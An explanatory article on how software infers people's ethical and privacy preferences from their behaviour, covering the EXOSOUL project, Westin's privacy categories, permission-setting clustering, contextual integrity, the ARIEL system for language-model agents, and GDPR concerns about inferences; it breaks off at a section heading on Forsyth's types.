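# Inferring a person's ethics and privacy preferences from behaviour

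## What it means to infer someone's ethics

Inferring a person's ethics means using what they do and say to model what they find right, wrong or acceptable, so that software can predict their choices or choose for them. The work draws on software engineering, moral philosophy, psychology and decision theory. It overlaps with older privacy research, in which software guesses which data a person would be willing to share. Most of these decisions are small. In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026) ask whether a digital assistant should switch off an ad blocker on an independent newspaper's site, lower the thermostat to save energy, or suggest an ethically sourced product when a cheaper one exists.

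They also ask about a queue at a public office, where an assistant holds a booking for its user, Marta, and a man in a wheelchair has a later slot. Should the assistant offer him her slot if it has only her past behaviour to go on?

That record quite possibly contains nothing useful. *First in, first out* is a fair rule, but as *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* points out, a queue system that follows it may not let people trade places. If every office Marta has dealt with used such a system, she has never given up her place online. An assistant that took this for selfishness would be mistaking the developer's idea of fairness for hers.

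### The vocabulary

An ethical profile is a stored model of one person's moral preferences, which software uses to predict that person's choices or make choices for them. For example, Marta's profile might record that she gives way to people in pain but not to people in a hurry. A privacy profile is a stored model of which data a person would share, with whom and for what purpose. One privacy profile often covers a group of similar users, such as Marta and the many others who would tell a clinic, but not a shopping app, about an illness.

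The ethics and privacy profiles depend on each other. *The Challenge of Human Dignity* gives the example of two self-driving cars heading for one parking space. The nearer car would normally take it, but the passenger in the other car has disclosed that he is in poor health. The nearer passenger's profile includes generosity towards such people, so her car gives way. If he had kept his health private, her car would have had no reason to do so. Likewise, in the queue, whether Marta's assistant learns about the wheelchair depends on what the wheelchair's owner lets the system disclose.

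Three more terms describe ways of judging an act. A norm, such as "first come, first served", is a legal, social or personal rule that requires, permits or forbids a kind of act. A consequentialist assessment judges an act by its expected good and bad results. In the swap, Marta loses twenty minutes and the man avoids an hour in a corridor. A virtue evaluation judges an act by the character or motive it expresses, as when a friend hears about the swap and calls Marta generous.

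A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. If Marta has turned down three requests to swap, the observer infers that she prefers to keep her place. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, for instance by ticking a box that says disabled people should go first. A moral weight is a number in a fitted model that measures how strongly one feature of a case sways a person's choice. If "uses a wheelchair" has a weight of 2 and "booked earlier" has a weight of 1, using a wheelchair counts twice as much.

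A robot can use such numbers to decide whom to help first. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that guides visitors around a shopping mall. It is taking Alice, who is with a small child and in a hurry, to the bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks for the pharmacy. Each has a profile that ranks reasons for precedence from 1 to 5. Bob gives people with a small child a 5, elderly people a 4 and people in a hurry a 3. The robot adds up the ranks that apply to each person, so under Bob's profile Alice scores 8 (5 + 3) and Bob scores 4. Under Alice's profile, she scores 7 and he scores 2. Both profiles favour Alice, so the robot continues to the bathroom.

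These ranks are not strictly fitted weights, since users can enter them at registration, though the robot may also start from defaults or learn from feedback. The arithmetic is the same in each case. It assumes fixed trade-offs in which a child and a hurry together can outweigh old age, which is a substantial claim about how anyone's morals work. Reichert and colleagues tested the system in simulation, and it consistently produced outcomes that fit the users' profiles. This is evidence that the robot follows a profile, but whether the profile fits a living person is a separate and harder question.

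### Four things that are easy to run together

Even for a single slot in a queue, what Marta does, what she would do, what she thinks is right and what she wants done in her name can all differ.

She keeps her slot, and the record contains no swaps. If the man came up to her in the waiting room, she would let him go ahead. She thinks it right for the office to call the most urgent case first, which may be a third person neither of them has noticed. She wants her assistant to leave the booking alone and message her. These four facts about her imply four different instructions for the assistant: keep the slot, give it up, sort everyone by urgency, or ask her.

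Only the first of these facts is in the log. Inferring what she would do from what she does requires an assumption about circumstances, because what someone would do depends on their dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way when certain circumstances arise. Donati and colleagues give the example of a kind person who reacts with frustration or detachment in a stressful, unsupportive workplace. Someone who sees that person only at work will misjudge them. The definition of preference that Donati and colleagues take from decision theory also depends on circumstances, since someone prefers one thing to another if and only if they choose it *whenever given the opportunity*, and Marta never had the opportunity.

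Knowing what someone would do doesn't establish what she thinks is right, because people often act against their own moral views. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) cites earlier psychological work to note that knowing the correct course does not guarantee following it. Sometimes the gap comes from incentives. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a free-rider problem with self-driving cars, where the best collective outcome is for everyone to adopt cars that minimise total harm, but each buyer has reasons to choose something else. A purchase record would reflect that incentive, but not the buyer's view of how cars in general ought to behave.

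Inferring someone's ethics includes inferring what they want done in their name, which is often forgotten. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), which studies people who use AI agents in strategic interactions, distinguishes two arrangements. A user can choose an action and instruct the AI to carry it out, or she can tell the AI her preferences and beliefs and let it pick the action she would prefer. The preferences are hers in both cases. Marta's assistant is in a worse position than either, because she has told it nothing and it has to guess. The same paper compares an AI that can only cooperate with one that can also defect. Someone who knows that she would sometimes defect could sensibly want the AI that can't. Her agent should then not act on a prediction of what she would do herself, even a perfect one.

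An assistant should presumably aim at the last of the four, since it acts on the user's authority. But Donati and colleagues describe their profile as a repertoire of rules for what the individual *would tend to do* in a given context, and then have the assistant do it for her. Often that will be fine, but it still assumes that she has authorised the assistant to act this way, and no amount of behavioural data can establish that.

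### Hard and soft ethics

The usual way to decide which matters an assistant should consult its user's morals on borrows the distinction between hard and soft ethics from Floridi's *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018). Hard ethics contributes to making, shaping or changing the law, so it can demand what the law forbids. Floridi calls this the Rosa Parks Principle, after her refusal to give up her bus seat to a white passenger when the law required it. Soft ethics covers the same ground but asks only what one ought to do over and above existing regulation, without breaking it, bypassing it or trying to change it. Anything soft ethics asks is therefore something the law permits, which is the Matthew Principle, named after "Render to Caesar" in Matthew's Gospel.

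Marta's slot in the queue and Parks's seat on the bus are both places that a person might give up to someone else, but the law was at issue only on the bus. No law governs giving up a slot in the queue, so that decision is a soft one.

Floridi argues that soft ethics is needed because compliance is "necessary but insufficient". Regulation separates legal moves from illegal ones but leaves open which of the legal moves are good. He draws the space for soft ethics as a trapezoid. The base is what is feasible, which widens as technology advances, the two sides are legal compliance and human rights, and the top is open. He cautions that hard and soft ethics are often tangled together in practice, and that soft ethics presupposes decent law. He writes that it would be a mistake to rely on soft ethics where governments and companies disregard human rights, and he names China, North Korea and Russia.

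Personal profiling is usually limited to soft ethics, partly because, on Donati and colleagues' account, the service that someone deals with implements hard ethics. A train booking site complies with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and the traveller's assistant decides whether to add a contribution to decarbonisation. A care robot must keep every patient safe, but it should also adapt to each one, for example by not forcing a pill on a patient where that would injure her dignity. Another reason, which seems at least as strong, is that a guess about someone's conscience is a bad basis for breaking the law. Parks chose to disobey and faced the consequences, but an assistant that inferred civil disobedience from a pattern of clicks would expose its user to consequences the user had not chosen.

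The engineers have simplified Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Reichert and colleagues equate hard ethics with laws and regulations, and soft ethics with the user's preferences. *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati and colleagues, 2023) describes hard ethics as compliance with norms and laws. Both versions leave out the Rosa Parks Principle. That is tolerable for a booking assistant, but it means the profile lacks what may be a person's strongest convictions.

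Donati and colleagues define soft ethics more broadly than Floridi does. They include what is morally good or desirable beyond compliance, but also "the space of freedom within what is permitted", the freedom to act on one's own priorities as long as they are lawful. In Floridi's version, the question is whether Marta *ought* to offer the slot. In the wider version, keeping it because she wants to be home by noon is also a soft-ethical preference. This makes a profile much easier to fill, since any lawful choice counts as evidence. But the profile then mixes moral convictions with matters of convenience, and an assistant that cannot tell them apart will not know which ones Marta would be ashamed to see overridden.

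### The EXOSOUL project

Much of this work belongs to EXOSOUL, an internal project of the University of L'Aquila in Italy and the nearby Gran Sasso Science Institute. Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) report in *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* that the project began more than ten years ago and brings together computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and lawyers. It responds to a complaint, described by Autili, Di Ruscio and colleagues (2019) in *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen’s Ethics and Privacy*, that digital systems increasingly make decisions for people without consulting them.

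The proposed remedy is a "software exoskeleton", a layer between the user and digital services that blocks or adapts any interaction the user would find unacceptable. The project's website, Exosoul, describes two mechanisms for it. *Active data* is personal data wrapped in code that governs its use, sharing and destruction according to the owner's preferences. The code includes a self-destruct routine modelled on programmed cell death. An *ethical actuator* sits inside an autonomous machine, between the part that decides and the part that moves, and intercepts behaviour that the user's preferences rule out. Both mechanisms need an accurate profile of the user's preferences to enforce.

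In *Exosoul*, Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues plan a hybrid approach that starts from the top down. A new user answers a questionnaire, and the software assigns her one of a few default profiles. A proxy program then inspects each site or app she visits. When an ethical question comes up, the proxy formulates it and passes it to an inference engine, which answers from her profile, and the proxy fills in the form or acts accordingly. She confirms the choices throughout, and her feedback gradually turns the default into a customised profile. The first questionnaire predicted behaviour poorly, and Alfieri and colleagues replaced it with one built on concrete scenarios, but they kept the idea that a starting profile needs constant updating through use. A shorter paper from the project, also called *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), explains that this is because people are hard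 to profile accurately by their moral preferences, so designers cannot finish the profiling before the system runs.

The approach relies heavily on confirmation, and if Marta must approve every choice, she may have delegated very little. The project's researchers complain that cookie notices are so complex and slow that they reduce to a choice between accepting and not accepting. Frequent requests for ethical confirmation could end up the same way, and the software would then refine her profile using clicks she made only to dismiss the requests.

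Exosoul argues against leaving all this to regulation, partly because full adherence to regulation and transparency criteria is very difficult or even impossible in practice, and the power to protect users stays with the companies that build the systems. Inverardi's *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect Ethics and Privacy of Users* adds that users can do little beyond accepting or refusing an interaction. This is a fair description, but it supports stronger enforcement at least as much as a private shield. The papers' better argument is that law neither can nor should cover every ethical decision, since a queue system could comply with every statute and still leave Marta's slot undecided.

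The exoskeleton may need the law anyway, because it can mediate only with services designed to communicate with it. Exosoul accepts that its users would deal only with the part of the digital world that meets their requirements, and expresses the hope that new economic incentives will persuade producers to take part. One attraction for producers is relief from liability, because responsibility shifts to users "according to their specified ethics". But holding Marta responsible for preferences that an inference engine attributed to her on thin evidence is much harder to defend than holding her responsible for preferences she specified herself.

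### What if the preferences are bad?

A tool that gives people's morals more force does so for people with bad morals too. Suppose Marta reliably gives way to people in wheelchairs unless they have tattoos. The man in Donati and colleagues' example has tattoos. A faithful profile of Marta would include the exception, and the tool would apply it to him.

Donati and colleagues acknowledge the problem and do not claim to solve it. They call this neutrality "a burden that we have to accept" and compare it to a free press, which people value whatever the papers print. They also agree with the philosopher Iason Gabriel that human preferences can be biased or harmful, so recording what users want is not enough. But they reply that eliciting a preference does not mean endorsing it, let alone acting on it. They say systems will have non-negotiable ethical constraints built in, which stop a preference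 from taking effect where it would be unlawful. Stricter laws therefore leave less room for the user's profile. They even see some value in recording dubious preferences, because this can prompt reflection and gives a realistic picture of the person.

This reply works against a user who wants help with fraud, but it does very little against the tattoo rule, because a private person who favours one stranger over another in a queue generally breaks no law, and most everyday unkindness is legal. Floridi's caution about decent law also applies to the reply, since limits drawn from bad statutes are bad limits. The press comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a newspaper prints what someone has decided to print, while the assistant would be acting on a pattern in Marta's past that she may never have noticed and might disown if she saw it. Confirmation is the better safeguard here, provided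 that the message includes the rule. Almost anyone would say yes to a message that only asked "Keep your 10:15 slot?"

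## Inferring privacy preferences from settings and sharing decisions

Software designers were guessing which data people would share long before anyone proposed an ethical profile. Predictions about privacy are also easier to test than predictions about ethics. When a weather app asks for a user's location, the user taps "allow" or "deny", and a researcher can compare that choice with the prediction.

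### Westin's three kinds of people

The oldest approach was to ask people for their opinions rather than observing their behaviour. Alan Westin, a professor of public law at Columbia University, consulted on more than 100 consumer surveys, and from 1990 he used a few questions to sort the American public by concern for privacy. Inverardi, Migliarini and Palmiero (2023), in *Systematic Review on Privacy Categorization*, list the four questions from the 1990 version: whether respondents were very concerned about threats to their personal privacy, whether businesses sought too much information from consumers, whether the federal government had been invading citizens' privacy since Watergate, and whether consumers had lost all control over who gets their information. He placed people who gave three or four worried answers in the high-concern group, those who gave two in the moderate group, and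 those who gave one or none in the low group.

By 2002 the public had been divided into three named groups. Privacy *fundamentalists*, about 25% of the public, put a very high value on privacy and want strong laws to protect it. The *unconcerned*, about 20%, see little reason to worry about privacy. The remaining 55% are *pragmatists*, who weigh each request for data on its merits and prefer consumer choice to legislation. This division helped to justify the American "notice and choice" regime, in which companies disclose what they do with data and consumers protect their own privacy, since a public made up mostly of pragmatists would presumably read the notices and choose well.

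The four questions cover the respondent's views of businesses and the government, not what she would share or with whom. A woman who cares a great deal about her medical records but trusts the law to protect them would give few worried answers. A man who decided years ago that protecting his privacy was hopeless would give several, and might then accept every cookie. The middle group is even harder to justify, because two worried answers out of four are no evidence that a person weighs anything.

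Hoofnagle and Urban (2014), in *Alan Westin's Privacy Homo Economicus*, supported this last objection with data from surveys of 2,203 Americans in 2009 and 2012. They sorted respondents using Westin's screening questions, then examined what each group knew. The pragmatists understood less about business practices and legal protections than either of the other groups. Many respondents believed that the law protected them more than it does. When Hoofnagle and Urban described actual new services that needed a lot of personal data, the pragmatists, like the fundamentalists, turned them down.

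Choices based on false beliefs can mislead anyone who infers preferences from them. If Marta accepts an app's terms because she wrongly believes that the law forbids the company to sell her data, her tap shows that she wanted the deal she thought she was getting. A profile that records the tap as "willing to have data sold" records the opposite of what she wants, and collecting more such taps won't correct the error.

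Westin's categories also predict behaviour poorly. In *Would a Privacy Fundamentalist Sell Their DNA for $1000*, Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues (2014) note that earlier research had found no robust correlation between the categories and what people did or intended to do. They then asked 884 people to answer Westin's questions and later to imagine themselves in three of 20 privacy scenarios. According to Inverardi and colleagues' summary, responses did not differ significantly between the three categories. The result is not conclusive, because the participants came from online panels, most were classified as fundamentalists, and they reported intentions rather than acting. Still, categories that cannot predict what people say they would do are unlikely to be better at predicting their actual behaviour.

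A much smaller study by Consolvo and colleagues (2005) suggests why. An app gave each of the 16 participants hypothetical requests for their location from people on a buddy list. Westin's categories again predicted the answers poorly. The answers depended on who was asking, in what circumstances, and what good or harm might come of sharing the location.

Kumaraguru and Cranor (2005) reviewed Westin's surveys and found that the questions changed from one index to the next. The 1993 medical index, for instance, counted whether someone had ever used a psychologist or psychiatrist. Most of the indices therefore cannot be compared, and a group may appear to grow or shrink because the questions changed.

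### Grouping people by their decisions

Later researchers started from decisions about particular data. They collected these decisions from many people, grouped the people who decided alike, placed each new user in one of the groups, and recommended that group's settings.

A small example shows what the steps assume. Suppose four people use a fitness app that records step count, location, heart rate, weight and sleep. All four share their step count. Anna also shares her location, and Ben his heart rate. Carla also shares her heart rate, weight and sleep, and Dario his location, weight and sleep.

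*Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues, 2022) gives each setting a weight of log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of users and *n* is the number who allow it. All four users share steps, so steps get a weight of log(4/4), which is zero. This is sensible, because a choice that everyone makes doesn't help identify which users are similar. Two users allow each of the other settings, so those each get a weight of log(4/2), or log 2.

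The similarity of two users is then the cosine of the angle between their weighted lists. In this example, it equals the number of settings they have in common, leaving out steps, divided by the square root of the product of the lengths of their lists. Carla and Dario have two in common out of three each, so their similarity is 2/√(3 × 3), or 0.67. Anna and Dario have one in common, which gives 1/√(1 × 3), or 0.58. Anna and Ben have none in common, so their similarity is zero.

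Now suppose that Anna is new and has decided only about steps and location. Dario is her closest match, so the software recommends that she share her weight and sleep as well. It bases these two recommendations about her body on one decision about location. Di Ruscio and colleagues explicitly assume that users with some settings in common will have others in common. That is often true across a large population, but nothing Anna did supports it in her case.

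With more users, researchers use an algorithm to group them. Di Ruscio and colleagues use K-medoids, which picks a few actual users as the centres of groups and assigns everyone else to the nearest centre. The researchers have to choose how many groups it makes, so when a paper reports three or seven kinds of user, that number may depend as much on their choice as on the users.

### Phone permissions

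The best-known work of this kind concerns Android phones. Lin, Liu, Sadeh and Hong (2014) analysed the code of 837 apps to find out why each one requested a permission, for example whether it used location for its own functions or passed it to an advertising library. They then collected 21,657 ratings in which 725 online workers said how comfortable they would be with a given combination of app, permission and purpose. Inverardi and colleagues report that people were most comfortable when an app used their location for its own functions, and uncomfortable when an advertising library took their private data.

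The ratings fell into four clusters. About 12% of people were "privacy conservatives", who disliked granting almost anything, 23% were "unconcerned", and about half were "fence-sitters". The remaining 18% or so were "advanced users", who objected to targeted advertising and analytics but would disclose a rough location. A single scale of privacy concern could wrongly place this last group halfway between the conservatives and the unconcerned, because its members firmly refuse some things and readily allow others.

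Comfort ratings are stated preferences, but in the same year Liu and colleagues studied users' actual choices, using ten days of data from 4.8 million users of LBE Privacy Guard, an app for managing permissions. They described each user by 12 numbers, with 1 for "allow" and −1 for "deny", and derived between three and six profiles. Their classifiers predicted users' decisions with more than 87% accuracy.

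That number is hard to interpret without knowing how well a much simpler rule would do. A related project on Internet-of-Things devices made a similar comparison. Its users chose among several "smart" default profiles, which matched their preferences with 82% accuracy, a 14% improvement over a naive default and a 12% improvement over the best single default for all users. So the best single default was already right about 70% of the time, and the profiles added a useful but limited amount.

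The 4.8 million users were also unusual. LBE Privacy Guard ran only on phones whose owners had unlocked the operating system, which takes some technical skill. Liu and colleagues then analysed only people who had at least 20 apps and had chosen "deny" or "ask" at least once. This excluded people who accept everything, who probably need the help most.

In 2016 Liu, Sadeh and others built a *personalised privacy assistant* and tried it on people's own phones. They derived seven privacy profiles from a first field study, which began with 131 Android users. The assistant used a short dialogue to assign each new user a profile, then recommended settings for her apps. In the trial, 49 people received recommendations and 23 did not. The first group accepted 78.7% of the recommendations and later revised only 5.1%. They also settled on their permissions faster than the control group and reported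 being satisfied with the help.

Acceptance is weak evidence that a recommendation was right, since a busy person accepts a reasonable-looking suggestion whether or not it fits her. The low rate of revision is stronger evidence, because the assistant also sent nudges about permissions, which gave people a chance to change their minds. The trial was too short to show whether the settings still suited anyone a year later.

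Permission records also miss people who protect their privacy by not sharing information. Wisniewski and colleagues (2017) surveyed 308 Facebook users and found a group they called "self-censors", who rarely touched the privacy settings but withheld a good deal of personal information. Software that read only their settings would classify them as unconcerned about privacy.

### The EXOSOUL fitness study

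The EXOSOUL researchers objected on principle to inferring privacy preferences from past settings. Di Ruscio and colleagues argue that these settings show what a person could do with the available options, which need not match what she believes about privacy. They wanted general questions that would reveal a moral attitude and carry over from fitness apps to train tickets.

Di Ruscio and colleagues used a dataset they describe as relatively small. Sanchez, Torre and colleagues (2020) had collected it with a questionnaire and a simulated fitness app for *A Recommendation Approach for User Privacy Preferences in the Fitness Domain*. The dataset covers 444 questions and settings, of which 202 concern fitness, 113 the app and 129 neither.

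They first tested whether people know their own type. Each participant had picked one of four labels: privacy conservative, unconcerned, fence-sitter or advanced user. A neural network that predicted these labels from participants' answers did little better than guessing. Its AUC was below 0.65 for all four labels, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random outsider. For 96.2% of participants, some people who had picked a different label gave very similar answers.

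Di Ruscio and colleagues conclude that self-assessment does not reflect a user's "real" category and that system administrators should not rely on it. The result supports the second conclusion better than the first, because it shows that users' labels and answers disagree without showing which is real. Two people with the same settings may choose different labels because "fence-sitter" is a vague term, or because one of them minds more about settings they both feel obliged to accept.

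The researchers then discarded the labels and used an algorithm to group participants by their answers into three profiles: *inattentive*, *attentive* and *solicitous*. They chose three beforehand, reasoning that other researchers mostly subdivide the middle group and that three attitudes are clearly distinct. A network trained on the new groups reached AUCs of 0.83, 0.85 and 0.76. These scores were much better than before, but the task was also much easier, because the network was recovering a pattern that the answers already contained. The network had failed to predict the labels participants chose for themselves, which were not computed from their answers.

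The study's main claim is that general questions, together with six "generalisable" ones about the app, such as whether the company seems trustworthy, separate users best. But in the reported scores, the full set of app questions gave the tightest groups. Among the subsets of general questions, the tightest groups came from how long participants took to complete the questionnaire and the simulator. Completion time is not a moral attitude, so tight groups are not necessarily meaningful.

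Di Ruscio and colleagues built a recommender, PisaRec, which completes a user's settings from those of similar people in the same group. They tested it by hiding part of each person's settings and checking how many of its recommendations matched. When PisaRec was given only a tenth of the settings, at most 70% of its recommendations were right, and it found less than 40% of the hidden settings. When it was given half, more than 70% of its recommendations were right in most configurations, and 85% in the best one, and it found up to 73% of the hidden settings.

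### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* explains why a general attitude to privacy predicts so little. The theory defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of its context. A flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. Changing any one of these can make a proper flow improper.

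Suppose Marta has epilepsy, and her assistant sends her diagnosis to her doctor so that he can plan for the next six months.

| Element | First flow | Second flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Marta's assistant | Marta's assistant |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Her manager |
| Subject | Marta | Marta |
| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Condition | To plan the next six months | To plan the next six months |

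Almost everyone would approve of the first flow and many people would be appalled by the second, even though the diagnosis is equally sensitive in both.

A single "privacy level" cannot represent preferences that depend on who receives the data. Suppose a designer scores data by sensitivity, with a diagnosis at 5 and a phone number at 2, and lets the software share anything scored at or below a level the user sets. No level fits both of Marta's choices, because she gives her doctor the diagnosis, which requires a level of at least 5, but refuses to give a shopping app her phone number, which requires a level below 2.

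The designer could keep the scale by scoring whole flows, so that "diagnosis to doctor" gets a 1 and "phone number to shopping app" a 4. Marta now fits at level 2 or 3. But the same ranking also has to work for other people. Marta would tell her doctor how much she drinks, but not her sister. Her colleague Paolo would tell his sister but not his doctor, because he worries about what goes into his medical record. Marta's choices require the sister to rank as more intrusive than the doctor, and Paolo's require the reverse. On a one-dimensional scale, the more open person accepts everything the more guarded person accepts, and more. Marta and Paolo each accept something the other refuses, so neither is more open.

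Giving each person their own ranking of flows would remove the contradiction, but the ranking alone would then explain their choices, making the level unnecessary.

*Measuring Privacy* applies the theory to surveys. Questions that leave out the recipient or the purpose are highly ambiguous, since each respondent has to supply her own. When researchers specify them, people give nuanced judgements, and much of the privacy paradox, the apparent gap between what people say about privacy and what they do, disappears. This fits the findings of Lin and colleagues about purposes and of Consolvo and colleagues about who was asking.

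The drawback of contextual integrity is the number of cases it creates. Five elements with a few values each combine into hundreds of information flows, and Marta will not judge them all. Software based on the theory has to infer most of her judgements from the few she has made.

### Language-model agents and ARIEL

Clustering deals with this by using other users' decisions, which requires everyone to send their decisions to a central database. A language model can work with just one person's record. Using a technique called *in-context learning*, its developer can list some of the user's earlier decisions in the prompt, describe the new request, and ask the model to predict the user's response.

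A model's general knowledge of what people find acceptable is a poor substitute for a person's own earlier decisions. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, compared the two using answers from two older surveys built on contextual integrity. They took 500 people from a survey about data that a voice assistant's provider might pass on, such as email content to a partner, and 302 from a survey about student data, such as a professor sending grades to parents. They gave the software 60 of each person's answers as earlier decisions and kept back ten for it to predict.

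The predictions were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of two rates, which is low if either rate is low. For the verdict "appropriate", the rates are the share of the software's "appropriate" verdicts that the person agreed with and the share of the person's "appropriate" verdicts that the software predicted. On the voice-assistant data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27.1 for "appropriate" when it relied on its general sense of privacy norms, and 79.0 with the person's 60 earlier decisions in the prompt. The earlier decisions were far more useful for prediction than knowledge of what people in general think, whatever those decisions are evidence of.

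In December 2025, Flemings and colleagues presented ARIEL, a system meant to be more reliable and easier to audit than relying on a model's output alone. It tries to establish whether an earlier decision logically entails the same decision about a new request. If Marta gave a bank her full social security number to open an account, she should be willing to give it part of the number for the same purpose. The reverse does not follow, since someone who would give the last four digits may well refuse to give the full number.

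ARIEL works in three stages:

1. A language model builds a ladder for each element of a request except the subject, who is always the same. Types of data go from least to most sensitive, and recipients from most to least trusted. Senders and conditions have ladders too. The model uses the person's earlier decisions where it can and general norms where it cannot. If Marta approved a request involving her parents and refused an identical one involving her friends, her parents get the more trusted rung.
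2. When a request arrives, ARIEL finds earlier requests that differ from it in at most one element, and the model places the two differing values on the ladder.
3. Fixed rules then apply. An earlier "yes" carries over if the new request is no higher on the ladder, and an earlier "no" carries over if it is no lower. If several earlier decisions apply, the majority wins. If none applies, or the vote is tied, ARIEL asks the user.

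ARIEL's third stage applies strict logic, but to a ladder that a language model has partly guessed. If the model puts housemates on the wrong rung, the conclusion follows logically but is wrong. Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's errors and traced ten to badly built ladders and five to values on the wrong rung. In the other five, the person's own answers conflicted. For example, one participant had refused to share bank details for making transactions but approved sharing them for no stated purpose.

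ARIEL's headline result, a 40.6% reduction in F1 error, comes from GPT-5 on the student data and covers only "appropriate" verdicts, where the person would approve of sharing. The baseline, in-context learning with permission to answer "undetermined", had an F1 score of 74.4. ARIEL scored 84.8, which reduced the shortfall from 100 from 25.6 to 15.2.

However, the two systems decided different sets of requests. The baseline decided 2,961 of the 3,020, while ARIEL decided 1,603 and referred the rest to the user.

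| GPT-5 on the student data | Requests answered | F1, "appropriate" | F1, "inappropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sense of norms | 3,020 | 62.9 | 55.6 |
| Earlier decisions in the prompt | 3,020 | 74.0 | 82.9 |
| The same, with "undetermined" allowed | 2,961 | 74.4 | 83.2 |
| ARIEL | 1,603 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| Earlier decisions in the prompt, on ARIEL's 1,603 | 1,603 | 82.0 | 88.6 |

The last row is the fair comparison because it covers only the requests that ARIEL chose to answer. Plain in-context learning scored 82.0 on those requests, so ARIEL's rules reduced the error by about 16%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the voice-assistant data, the scores were nearly equal, at 87.2 and 87.0. Most of ARIEL's advantage comes from identifying which requests can be decided from a person's record.

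Passing requests to the user when it would otherwise have to guess makes ARIEL safer than an assistant that can't detect when it is guessing. On the student requests that ARIEL passed to the user, in-context learning scored only 65.3 for "appropriate", yet when GPT-5 could abstain, it did so just 59 times in 3,020. The drawback is that ARIEL would interrupt the user to decide nearly half of the student requests and about a quarter of the voice-assistant ones. The software exoskeleton has the same confirmation problem, though ARIEL at least has a principled way to choose what to ask about.

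ARIEL also has some of the same problems as scales. It uses a separate ladder for each element, which is much better than one level for the whole person, but the order of each ladder is fixed. Flemings and colleagues point out that someone may consider her income more sensitive than her social security number with a parent, but less sensitive with a friend. They leave ladders that vary with the context to future work.

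A deeper limit, which Flemings and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that nobody in either survey shared any data. People judged descriptions of data flows in a single sitting, without an AI agent in mind, and in the student survey the data belonged to "a student". ARIEL's score therefore measures how well software predicts a person's judgments about what is acceptable. We don't yet know whether it would predict what she does with her own data, or what she wants an agent to do with it. ARIEL also helped a small model, Gemma 3 4B, more than it helped the large ones, so newer, stronger models may benefit less from its ladders.

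### When the inference is the intrusion

All these systems use inference to protect people, but a conclusion about someone is itself personal information that they may never have chosen to disclose. For example, a shopping assistant could infer from Marta's orders that she has epilepsy, which she has told only her doctor.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (May 2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues examined how people react to inferences drawn about them from their chats. They ran the exported chat histories of 18 regular ChatGPT users through a tool that extracts facts from the messages and then derives further claims about the person. In each of six categories, such as relationships, interests and goals, each participant picked one inference that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. Participants rated the resulting 215 inferences (one was missing) on five-point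 scales.

Participants' average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they reported more curiosity than distress. One compared the tool to a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest for the 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. When an inference surprised participants, they objected more to how the system could have made it than to its content.

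Participants rated 166 of the inferences (77%) as accurate, but considered 23 of those not worth the system's knowing. Fifteen inferences were accurate and clearly unwelcome, including one about a participant's legal records that touched on gender identity. Another 22 made participants uncomfortable because they were wrong. In one case, a participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool attributed details from it to the participant. Errors like this matter for ethical profiles, since a person who asks for help with an essay defending euthanasia may be doing homework rather than expressing their own view.

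When participants rated who should have access to an inference, the recipient mattered most. Their average comfort was 3.75 with the AI platform using it to improve later conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it, and 2.34 with outside tools that act on the user's behalf using it. Contextual integrity applies here too, to information that the subject never sent. The low rating for outside tools should worry designers of personal assistants, although several participants had trouble imagining what such tools were.

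Eighteen Americans, mostly young and comfortable with AI, cannot represent the public. People who dread this sort of profiling are also unlikely to use ChatGPT regularly, so the sample probably underrepresents them. The inferences came from the researchers' own tool, so they show what a system could conclude from a chat history, not what OpenAI stores. The finding that most people object to something is probably more reliable than the average comfort rating of 4.0.

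*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a personalised agent's choices can reveal the profile behind them, so hiding the profile is not enough to keep it private.

Article 9 of the EU's GDPR prohibits processing personal data "revealing" religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health and several other matters, unless an exception applies. The exception most relevant to an assistant is the user's explicit consent. It makes little difference whether the user stated the belief or the software inferred it. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that the article covered data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation, even though the data did not mention it.

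The GDPR does not define a philosophical belief. A record that Marta gives up her place to people in pain may not reveal one. A record that she avoids animal products on principle, or refuses to buy from arms manufacturers, is much more likely to, and a useful ethical profile would contain many such records. Running the software on her own phone may not put it outside the GDPR, which exempts what people do with data for purely personal purposes but still applies to companies that provide them with the means.

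Consent is also harder to give here than for ordinary data. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, but when Marta installs the assistant, neither she nor its developer knows what it will infer about her. She may not expect the conclusions she would most want to refuse.

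## Predicting conduct from a person's type

A newly installed assistant has no record of the user's decisions to learn from. In the top-down approach, researchers instead use a questionnaire to measure her general moral outlook and personality, sort her into a type, and predict that she will act as people of that type do. If this worked, Marta's assistant could learn from her answers to fifteen minutes of questions what to do about the queue, the thermostat and the ad blocker, even if the questions mentioned none of them.

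### Forsyth's four types

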